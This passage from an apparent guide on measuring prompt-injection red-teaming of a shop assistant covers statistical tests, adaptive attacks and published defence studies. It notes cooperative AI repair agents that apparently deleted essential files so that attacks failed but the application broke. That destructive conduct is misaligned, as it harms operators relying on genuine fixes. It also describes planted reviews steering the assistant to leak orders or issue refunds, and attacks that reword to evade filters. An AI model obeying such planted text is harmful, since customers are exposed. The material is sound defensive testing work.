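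An unpaired test comparing 14 of 20 with 5 of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.010, so pairing didn't strengthen the evidence here. Pairing helps most when the same goals tend to be hard in both rounds. In this case, its main benefit is showing which goal got worse.

That goal is to make the assistant answer in French. All ten attempts failed in round 1, but six of ten succeeded in round 2. Six successes are too many to dismiss as luck, though one might have been. According to the log, the defenders had added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to use the customer's preferred language. The planted review includes a false statement that the customer reads only French, and the model often treats it as the customer's preference. The defenders can take the language from the customer's account settings instead.

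This fault would not have shown up in the overall rate. It matters even if a French reply seems harmless, because the model now treats a stranger's review as a source of facts about the customer. Another attacker might use the same weakness to claim that she has asked for a refund.

### How large a change the tests can detect

An 80% chance of detecting a real change is a common target, known as 80% power. If two rounds use different goals, the number of goals needed in each is roughly

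*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. The factor of 7.84 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% power.

| Fall in the per-goal rate | Goals needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 40% to 10% | About 30 |
| 40% to 20% | About 80 |
| 40% to 30% | About 350 |
| 10% to 5% | About 430 |

With only 20 goals in each round, a team would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 40% to 20%. A p-value above 0.05 from such a small test is therefore very weak evidence that the fixes failed.

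Using the same goals in both rounds can reduce the number needed. If the fixes repair 20% of goals and break none, about 40 goals are enough for the exact test to detect the fall from 40% to 20%. If they repair 25% and break 5%, the team needs about 60. For a difference of 25 percentage points, Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test needed 49 pairs on average to reach 80% power, while the mid-p version needed 43. They warn against planning a study with these averages because the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the actual rates.

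Most of the shop's OWASP categories have far fewer goals or attacks than this. The table shows the replay results for four of them and the lowest p-value that McNemar's exact test could produce, which would require every attack's result to change in the same direction.

| Category | Attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure | 8 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0.008 |
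| LLM03:2026 Excessive agency | 10 | 18 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 0.002 |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | 4 | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 0.125 |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden context exposure | 3 | 36 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 0.25 |

A category needs at least six attacks whose results changed between rounds before the exact test can give a p-value below 0.05. False promises about returns fell from 20% to 10% of attempts, but four attacks are too few to show that the assistant has become better at resisting such attacks in general. Even treating all 160 attempts in the two rounds as independent, which exaggerates the evidence, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

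For refunds outside the return period, the direct requests to the refund tool are better evidence than any statistical test.

### Testing several categories at once

Each extra comparison makes a team more likely to mistake chance variation for progress. If a team tested each of eight categories at the 5% level and none had changed, it would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one "significant" change.

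Suppose a larger company has enough goals to test eight categories. The four lowest p-values are listed below, and the other four are all greater than 0.1. Two common corrections set a stricter threshold for each one.

| Category | *p* | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Prompt injection | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Misinformation | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
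| Improper output handling | 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |

Holm's method divides 0.05 by eight to get the threshold for the lowest p-value, by seven for the next, and so on. The team works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, so here it can claim an improvement only in excessive agency. This keeps the chance of even one false claim at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets each threshold by multiplying 0.05 by the category's position on the list and dividing by eight. The team finds the highest p-value that is within its threshold and accepts that result and all those with lower p-values, so it can also claim an improvement in prompt injection. This method limits the expected share of false claims among those the team makes. It misses fewer real changes than Holm's method but allows more false claims.

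Without a correction, the company would have claimed four improvements. Holm's method is better for deciding whether to launch, while Benjamini-Hochberg is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a free software library for such tests, shows the effect on a published ranking of nine language models that had all answered the same 14,042 exam questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Before correction, a standard test gives each of those three gaps a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03, so an analyst who tested only one of them would have declared a winner. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores. A paired test on their answers to each question might have found some of the three gaps significant.

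A team has to correct for every comparison it makes, including those it leaves out of its report. The shop decides before round 1 to compare only prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency, since no other category has six or more goals or attacks. With three comparisons, Holm's threshold for the lowest p-value is 0.0167, so the prompt injection result, at 0.012, is significant. With eight comparisons, the threshold would be 0.00625 and the same result would not be significant.

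The shop doesn't apply a correction when deciding whether to investigate a new failure. The French replies needed attention as soon as the testers saw them, whatever the p-value for the category.

### When the mix of attacks changes

A combined rate can rise even though the rate in every category falls:

| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 88 of 160 (55%) |
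| Both | 80 of 200 (40%) | 94 of 200 (47%) |

The combined rate rises because the team made most of its round 2 attempts in category B, where attacks succeed more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can easily happen with fresh attacks, because attackers tend to spend more time where they are succeeding.

The reversal can also make results look better than they are. If the rates had risen to 25% in A and 65% in B, but the team had made 160 attempts in A and only 40 in B, the combined rate would have fallen from 40% to 33%.

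Comparing the rounds category by category avoids the problem. If a manager insists on one figure, the team can weight the categories the same way in both rounds. With half the weight on each category, the rate falls from 40% to 35%. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the within-category comparisons into one p-value. Here it gives about 0.3, so the data don't show a clear improvement, but they don't support the claim that the assistant got worse either.

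This reversal cannot occur in the replay set as long as every attack runs the same number of times in each round. If testers drop a few attacks, for example because a page has moved and they no longer work, the mix of attacks within the category changes, and the same reversal can occur between the category's goals.

### What a lower rate can hide

An attack success rate needs other measures beside it, because an assistant that refuses every message has a rate of 0% but is useless. Similarly, in the medical trial described by Chouldechova and colleagues, better survival alone wouldn't show which treatment was superior, because doctors would also ask about side effects.

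The shop therefore sends the same 200 ordinary customer questions in each round, along with its 20 prompt injection goals:

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts at the 20 goals | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Goals reached in ten attempts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 196 of 200 (98%) | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Ordinary questions wrongly refused | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
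| Attacks flagged by the filters | 50 of 200 (25%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Successful attacks that no filter flagged | 48 of 200 (24%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Ordinary questions flagged | 2 of 200 (1%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Attempts needed to reach half the goals | About 3 | More than 10 |

The fixes made the assistant somewhat less useful. It now refuses or wrongly answers ten questions that it used to answer correctly, and it correctly answers two that it used to get wrong. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this change. Most of the new failures are refusals to tell customers what reviewers think of a product, because the defenders told the assistant to be suspicious of reviews. The assistant now answers 94% of the questions correctly, which is below the shop's exit criterion of 95%, so the defenders have to loosen that instruction before round 3.

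It makes sense to give usefulness the same statistical treatment as security. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents that ask for clarification, applies the exact McNemar test and paired intervals to both attack success and task completion. A team that tests security carefully but usefulness only casually will tend to miss fixes that make the application less useful.

The shop should also check whether the assistant answers the customer correctly during an attack. In some round 2 attempts, the attack fails because the assistant ignores the planted instruction, but the assistant still doesn't tell her whether the kettle is noisy.

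Detection matters because staff can delete a malicious review before it reaches more customers. But some attacks that filters miss may fail anyway, so *Confidently Wrong* tests missed attacks on live models to see which ones work. The shop's equivalent is the number of successful attacks that no filter flagged, which falls from 48 to 12.

The extra alerts may not help much in practice. Suppose the live site has 10,000 conversations a day and ten of them contain an attack. If the filters flag 55% of attacks and 7% of ordinary conversations, staff will see about 700 false alarms and five or six real ones each day, and will soon stop reading the alerts.

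The number of attempts needed for a first success indicates how much effort an attack takes. In round 1, three attempts per goal would have reached about half the goals. In round 2, ten attempts reached only a quarter, so the shop knows only that reaching half would take more than ten. Averaging over just the goals that testers reached could be badly misleading, though it would give an exact number. If one goal takes one attempt and another takes nine, the average is five. If a fix then blocks the harder goal, the average drops to one, and the assistant looks easier to attack although it has become safer.

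### Repeated attack and repair in RvB

Researchers have started to automate this cycle of attack and repair. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a system and another repair it between rounds. They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who attacked Llama 2. Their first experiment used a pharmacy management web application with ten known vulnerabilities. The attacker wrote a report on each weakness it found, and the defender used the reports to edit the source code. The cycle ran for up to five rounds.

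A repair counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The share of vulnerabilities repaired reached 80% in round 3 and 90% in round 5. Huang and colleagues also tested a cooperative group of agents with no opponent. In up to 60% of that group's cases, the attack failed but the application no longer worked, for instance because an agent had deleted essential files. This never happened in the adversarial version. A team that counted only failed attacks would have recorded the cooperative group's broken applications as successful repairs.

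The paper describes "fake" defence as an attack that fails only because the repair broke the application, but its formula counts every failed attack, including those stopped by genuine repairs. The 60% comes from the service disruption rate, which the paper defines clearly.

The result is promising, but it comes from only ten vulnerabilities in one application, and the 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten is about 60% to 98%. Huang and colleagues also take the rise in successful exploits from five to seven as a sign that the attacker improved, but this count is cumulative and could not have fallen.

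Their second experiment lasted four rounds and is closer to the shop's situation. The defender wrote rules for a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests before a model answers them. The researchers chose a model with weak safety training so that blocking would depend mostly on the guardrail. The attacker had up to 30 attempts at each harmful request. The share of requests for which every attempt failed rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per breach rose from 1.50 to 11.09.

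This is progress, but the attacker still succeeded with 55% of the requests in the last round. A program can also easily make eleven attempts. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole fourth round, including both attack and defence, would have cost $4.31 at public prices. The average of 11.09 leaves out requests for which the attacker never got an answer, so it probably understates how much harder the attacks became.

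When attacks from earlier rounds were replayed, later guardrails blocked more of them. Part of that improvement may be chance, because the replayed attacks had all just succeeded, and some might have failed on a second try even against the same guardrails.

False alarms stayed close to zero, but the defender had checked its rules against the same kind of harmless requests while writing them. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the number blocked rose from 96 to 99 out of 100. If only three results changed, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. The initial 96% is more interesting than the rise, because the same guardrail stopped none of the attacks written specifically to defeat it.

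### What a zero means in ACEA

A success rate of zero can mean a strong defence or a weak attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, show how to tell which by testing the same attacker against a deliberately weak defence. In their platform, a "round" is a single exchange in which the attacker sends one message, the defence blocks or allows it, and the model's reply gets a score. The attacker receives hints from earlier exchanges, but unlike the shop, the platform doesn't repair the defence between rounds.

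They tested a three-stage filter and a minimal defence that asks a model one yes-or-no question about each message. Each defence ran on a large and a small model and protected several chatbots that held invented secrets. These are the attack success rates against three of the chatbots, over 30 exchanges per run:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter, large model | 0% | 3% | 0% |
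| Three-stage filter, small model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal defence, large model | 4% | 0% | 63% |
| Minimal defence, small model | 13% | 0% | 70% |

With Ministral 3B, the attacker beat the weakest defence in 21 of 30 exchanges, so it could clearly get secrets out of that chatbot. Its 0% success rate against the three-stage filter is therefore good evidence that the filter works. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker scored 0% even against the weakest defence, probably because the chatbot refused the attacks by itself, so the filter's near-perfect result with that model is almost no evidence that the filter works.

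Shen and colleagues measure this directly by recording what stopped each attack. In one run, the minimal defence had a 100% defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the chatbot refused all 30 attacks unaided. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examines how far guardrails account for refusals, has a similar limitation in one of its ten paired comparisons. Attacks on one model never succeeded under either condition, so the test couldn't detect a difference.

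The individual figures in ACEA are rather unstable. Three runs of the weakest defence with GPT-4o gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each exchange independently had a 13% chance of success, only about one in 70 runs of 30 exchanges would produce no successes. But exchanges in the same run probably resemble one another, since the attacker uses what it learned from earlier ones. Most other figures in the table come from a single run. The platform also did not record which model each chatbot used, so Shen and colleagues worked out the names from server logs, and they were less certain about Gemini than about the other two.

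The shop also has a suspicious result, since none of its 160 replay attempts on other customers' orders succeeded in either round. To find out whether the attacks were too weak, the team makes a separate copy of the assistant, turns off the check on who owns an order, and runs the eight attacks again. This time, 51 of 160 attempts reveal a planted order, so the attacks are strong enough for a fair test.

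In the round 2 log, 113 of the attempts on the normal version failed because the model never requested the other customer's order. The other 47 failed because the ownership check refused the model's request. If the provider changed the model, it might request the order in those 113 cases too, so the developers add the ownership check to the tests that run after every code change.

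## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

When testers replayed the planted reviews in round 2, they reached 25% of the 20 prompt injection goals, down from 70% in round 1. This is good evidence that the repaired assistant resists those 20 reviews. But an attacker whose review stops working will write another one. The defenders added filter rules for reviews and told the assistant in its system prompt to be suspicious of them, and either change might work only on reviews that look like the old ones.

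### Fresh attacks in round 2

From Tuesday to Thursday of week 6, the two attackers read the new system prompt and filter rules and write a new review for each of the 20 goals. They may try up to 200 wordings per goal. A script then runs the best review for each goal ten times in fresh sessions, with the same judge as in the replay. These 200 attempts are in addition to the 400 in the schedule. The trial wordings don't count towards the result because the attackers pick the best review for each goal, and part of its success in the trials may be luck.

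The new reviews reach 11 of the 20 goals, or 55%, with a Wilson interval of about 34% to 74%.

| | Reached by the fresh review | Not reached by the fresh review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached on replay | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not reached on replay | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Both sets of reviews ran against the same frozen version, so differences in the defences can't explain the gap. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, so another 20 goals might show a smaller gap. Regardless of the test result, someone who has read the defences can reach seven goals that looked safe on replay. Counting both sets, attackers can reach at least 12 of the 20 goals.

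The gap alone doesn't prove that the defenders only blocked specific wordings, because the fresh reviews may be better attacks. Their writers had three days and saw how the assistant responded to each trial, whereas the testers finalised the original reviews before round 1 without tuning them.

For the same reason, the shop can't compare the 55% with round 1's 70% and report a 15-point improvement. The attacks and the attackers' effort changed along with the defences. Better attackers could hide a large improvement, and tired ones could make it look as if the defences had improved when they hadn't. A difference of three goals in 20 could also easily be chance.

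For a fairer comparison, the team also runs the 20 fresh reviews against its saved copy of the round 1 assistant. They reach 16 goals there, compared with 11 on the repaired round 2 version. The fixes therefore seem to help against reviews the defenders had never seen, but less than the replay suggested, where the number of goals reached fell from 14 to five. The comparison probably understates the improvement somewhat, because the attackers chose wordings that worked against the round 2 version.

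### Four servers with different defences

The shop also wants to know which of its defences stopped the attacks. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to answer this for five categories of OWASP's 2025 list. He built four small test servers that imitate an LLM application. The first has no defences. The second has only a refusal filter, which looks for eight patterns typical of known attacks and returns a fixed refusal. The third has only budget controls: a cap on reply length, a single permitted model, and a limit of five requests per second per address. The fourth has both sets of defences, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes credentials and personal data from messages.

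An attack program ran 17 fixed tests against each server and counted findings, meaning responses that showed a weakness. One test could produce several findings.

| 2025 category | Tests | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
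| LLM06 Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07 System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third servers each add one kind of defence to the undefended server, so the fall from 25 to 6 is a difference between two alternatives, not steady progress over successive steps.

The refusal filter stopped the prompt injection and system prompt leakage tests, as intended. The excessive agency findings disappeared only on the fourth server, most likely because of the login for the tool list. The budget controls stopped the unbounded consumption tests, as intended. The findings for prompt injection, disclosure and system prompt leakage also disappeared on the server with those controls, although nothing on it was designed to prevent them.

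The rate limit caused this, because the program sent all its tests from one address and the server rejected every request after the first five in a second. The disclosure tests needed several messages, and the server cut them off before the leak could happen. It would still have leaked its secrets to anyone who sent requests more slowly. Of the 34 findings that disappeared with the budget controls in place, 24 were in the three categories those controls weren't meant to cover.

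Maiorano explains this effect clearly and warns that relaxing the rate limit later will bring the disclosure problem back. But his conclusion overstates what budget controls do by listing disclosure among the categories they fix. The fourth server has the same rate limit, so its zero for disclosure doesn't show that removing credentials from messages works either.

He then tested the refusal filter on reworded attacks, using a larger set of 60 attack messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each message five times, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original's trigger words. The share of prompt injection messages that the filter blocked fell from 20% (4 of 20) to 5% (5 of 100). For system prompt leakage, the share fell from 25% (2 of 8) to 0% (0 of 40).

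The filter's block rates before rewording are at least as informative as the drops. The filter had removed every prompt injection finding in the 17-test set, but it blocked only a fifth of the prompt injection messages in the larger set before anyone reworded them. The drop for system prompt leakage is based on only two blocked messages out of eight. Both drops are statistically significant by Maiorano's test, but the test treats five rewordings of one message as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. The filter looks for trigger words and the rewordings avoid them, so the result is weak evidence of how other kinds of filter would perform.

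The rate limit distorted the results of this experiment too. At first the servers with budget controls appeared to block at least 98% of messages, because the script was sending messages too fast. With a pause of 0.3 seconds between messages, the budget server blocked none, and the fully defended server did no better than the refusal filter alone.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter, and the block rates didn't change. He cautiously concludes that the model's own safety training added no measurable protection against these messages. But the test counted a message as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal phrase or the server returned an error code, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

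The study has one author, and he ran the tests with a proprietary program. Its main results come from simple stand-ins that give fixed responses, so all ten repetitions on each server produced identical counts and don't measure how much a real model's responses vary. The counts also aren't success rates, so a fall from 40 findings to 25 doesn't mean that attacks succeed 38% less often. The method of changing one defence at a time is worth copying, but the shop shouldn't use the table to choose its defences.

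### How published defences fared

Rewording is a weak form of adaptation, because the program that rewrites the message gets no feedback on whether the new wording worked. A real attacker looks at the response to each attempt and changes the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. The attacks came from programs that search for better attacks, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

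These are some of their results in AgentDojo, the set of simulated settings that CAISI also used:

| Model and defence | One fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting (markers around untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON (a second run to expose planted instructions) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
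| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 72% |

In the last row, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so any filter tested on that model with that attack would have looked perfect. PIGuard was the most effective defence against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

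The gap between the two attack columns partly reflects persistence rather than adaptation, because the fixed attack was a single template while the search could make up to 800 tries per scenario. Where the search succeeded, though, it took a median of only 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which someone writing reviews for the shop wouldn't see. The models date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better, although repeated attempts still succeeded in some scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.

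As a group, people did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini is closer to the shop's, because the defenders had repaired a model and wanted to know if the repair worked. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and then testing it in two ways. They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. Then they let their attack programs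 adapt to Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, extracting a passport number through a calendar tool, the strongest program still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues write that without the second test they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

Their rates aren't comparable with the shop's 25% and 55%. The attack programs produced several planted texts, and the best of them worked in 94.6% of test conversations. The tests also covered only the model, not the other safeguards in Google's products. But in both pairs of figures, the repair looks better against old attacks than against new ones.

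OpenAI has turned this kind of testing into a continuous process for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that learns from its successes and failures. It can test an attack in a simulator and read the browser agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the other safeguards. According to the company, the attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and one discovery led OpenAI to give all Atlas users a newly trained model.

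The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### A procedure for the shop

The shop can adapt these methods to its own assistant at modest cost, starting by switching off one new defence at a time and rerunning both sets of reviews. The numbers below are goals reached out of 20.

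| Version of the assistant | Original reviews | Fresh reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both new defences | 5 | 11 |
| New filter rules switched off | 10 | 12 |
| New system prompt removed | 8 | 15 |
| Neither (saved round 1 version) | 14 | 16 |

On the original reviews, the filter rules look more valuable than the system prompt, because switching them off doubles the number of goals reached. On the fresh reviews, switching them off adds only one goal, while removing the system prompt adds four. The rules seem to recognise mainly the old wordings, while the system prompt's instruction to be suspicious of reviews seems to work more generally. With only 20 goals, differences this small could be chance, so the table is a guide to what the defenders should examine next.

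If two defences would each stop the same attack, switching off just one changes nothing, and a team that tests only this way could conclude that both are useless. Adding each defence to the unprotected version shows what it does alone, which is why the table includes all four combinations. Five defences would give 32 combinations, so most teams would have to settle for removing each one from the full set and adding each one to the unprotected version.

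Maiorano's rate limit could have misled the shop in the same way, so the shop turns off its request limits for these tests and logs which step stopped each attempt. If the log shows that 40 attempts to see another customer's order ended in "too many requests", the team still doesn't know whether the assistant would have revealed the order.

Next, someone rewords all 20 original reviews, not just those that worked in round 1. She then checks the new wordings on the saved round 1 version, where they reach 13 goals compared with the originals' 14, so the rewording hasn't ruined the attacks. On the round 2 version they reach nine. Between the two versions, the number of goals reached falls by nine with the original wordings but by only four with the new ones, which suggests that more than half of the apparent improvement depends on the exact wording.

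Tests should assume that the attacker knows how the defences work, a long-standing rule in security research that Nasr and colleagues follow. Their search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on one model when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full details.

The report should list the attackers' resources beside the success rate, because a rate of 55% after three days might be 75% after three weeks. The shop recorded two attackers, three days, up to 200 trial wordings per goal, and full access to the system prompt, filter rules and log. The limit of 200 is reasonable for an automated search, since Nasr and colleagues found that theirs usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. The shop gives the attackers the same resources in round 3, because otherwise a lower rate might only mean that they had less time.

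Finally, the team withholds some tests from the defenders. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 2.5, training it on attacks through an email tool but not a calendar tool. The strongest attack program's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. The other two programs showed no such pattern, so testing with only one program could have given the wrong impression in either direction.

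Before anyone sees the results, the shop randomly picks ten of the 20 fresh reviews and withholds them from the defenders, as it already does with ten attacks in the replay set.

### Limits on what a fooled model can do

Filters, system prompts and model training are meant to stop the model from obeying an attacker. How well these defences work depends on what the attacker writes, so attackers can keep looking for a wording that gets through. A permission check in ordinary code, such as the refund tool's check on an order's age, doesn't depend on the wording.

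OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more weight on such limits than the Atlas post did three months earlier. It compares successful attacks to the tricks people use on human staff, and says that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss the more developed attacks. Spotting one is like spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. Outside researchers reported one attack, a planted email, that worked in 50% of tests.

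OpenAI compares the model to a customer support worker who can hand out refunds. The company expects some customers to deceive him, so its systems cap what he can give away. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human employee in the same position would have and building them around the model. In ChatGPT, one such control checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outside party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this works.

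The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that design choices about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can limit a weakness or amplify it.

Some researchers go further and have the model plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted review can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their main tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. They also note that the approach suits only some tasks. The shop assistant could plan to look up the customer's order and summarise the kettle's reviews, but it couldn't plan properly for a request like "do whatever the help article recommends", because the right action depends on text it hasn't read yet.

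When the shop tests the limits it enforces in code, it assumes that an attacker completely controls the model. A tester writes requests by hand and sends them directly to every tool, as she did with the refund tool.

Limits enforced in code also leave gaps. In round 2, the server refused every request for a stranger's order, but a new attack still obtained such an order through an error message that bypassed the check. The refund rules can't prevent an unwanted refund that meets all of them. If a customer bought a kettle ten days ago, for example, a planted review could make the assistant refund it while she is asking about something else. A confirmation button that the website displays and the model can't press would stop this, as long as she reads it. Permission checks also can't detect false statements about the returns policy.

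The shop therefore needs both kinds of defence, but for different purposes. Model-level defences reduce the number of successful attacks and are often the only protection against false statements. Shi and colleagues found that they can also reinforce each other. In the calendar scenario, the strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against the old model with a warning in the prompt, 94.6% against the new model with training alone, and 6.2% against the new model with the warning. However, the warning was an instruction not to reveal any private information, which would be awkward for an assistant that has to tell customers about their own orders. Even 6.2% would be far too high if each success exposed a stranger's address, so access to orders has to depend on the server's check.

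This also affects how worried the shop should be about its 55% attack success rate. The 20 goals are harmless instructions, and the shop could tolerate many successes if code blocked every harmful action an attacker might request through the same reviews. If the assistant could still email strangers, the same rate would be a reason not to launch.

### Why the replay set is still useful

The replay set is still useful. A script can run all 1,000 of its attempts, including those aimed at the 20 goals, in a day with little human effort. The fresh reviews took two people three days, and the result depended on their skill and on how many good ideas they had that week. If one attacker leaves before round 3, the fresh results will be harder to compare with earlier ones, but the replay set will stay the same.

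It also catches regressions, such as the French replies in round 2. Attackers looking for new ideas might never have retried a review that failed ten times in round 1.

Attacks developed against an undefended model sometimes work better than attacks adapted to its defences. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds using eight defences and three attack programs. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and the older attacks did better in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences give an attack program confusing feedback without making the model much safer. In the shop, too, an old review still achieves one of the attackers' goals that their new review doesn't, so a team that tested only new attacks would have missed that weakness.

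After round 2, the shop saves all 20 fresh reviews, including the nine that failed, as a second fixed set to run unchanged in round 3. It reports their results separately from those of the original 20, so the original set's round 3 result can be compared directly with its earlier 70% and 25%.
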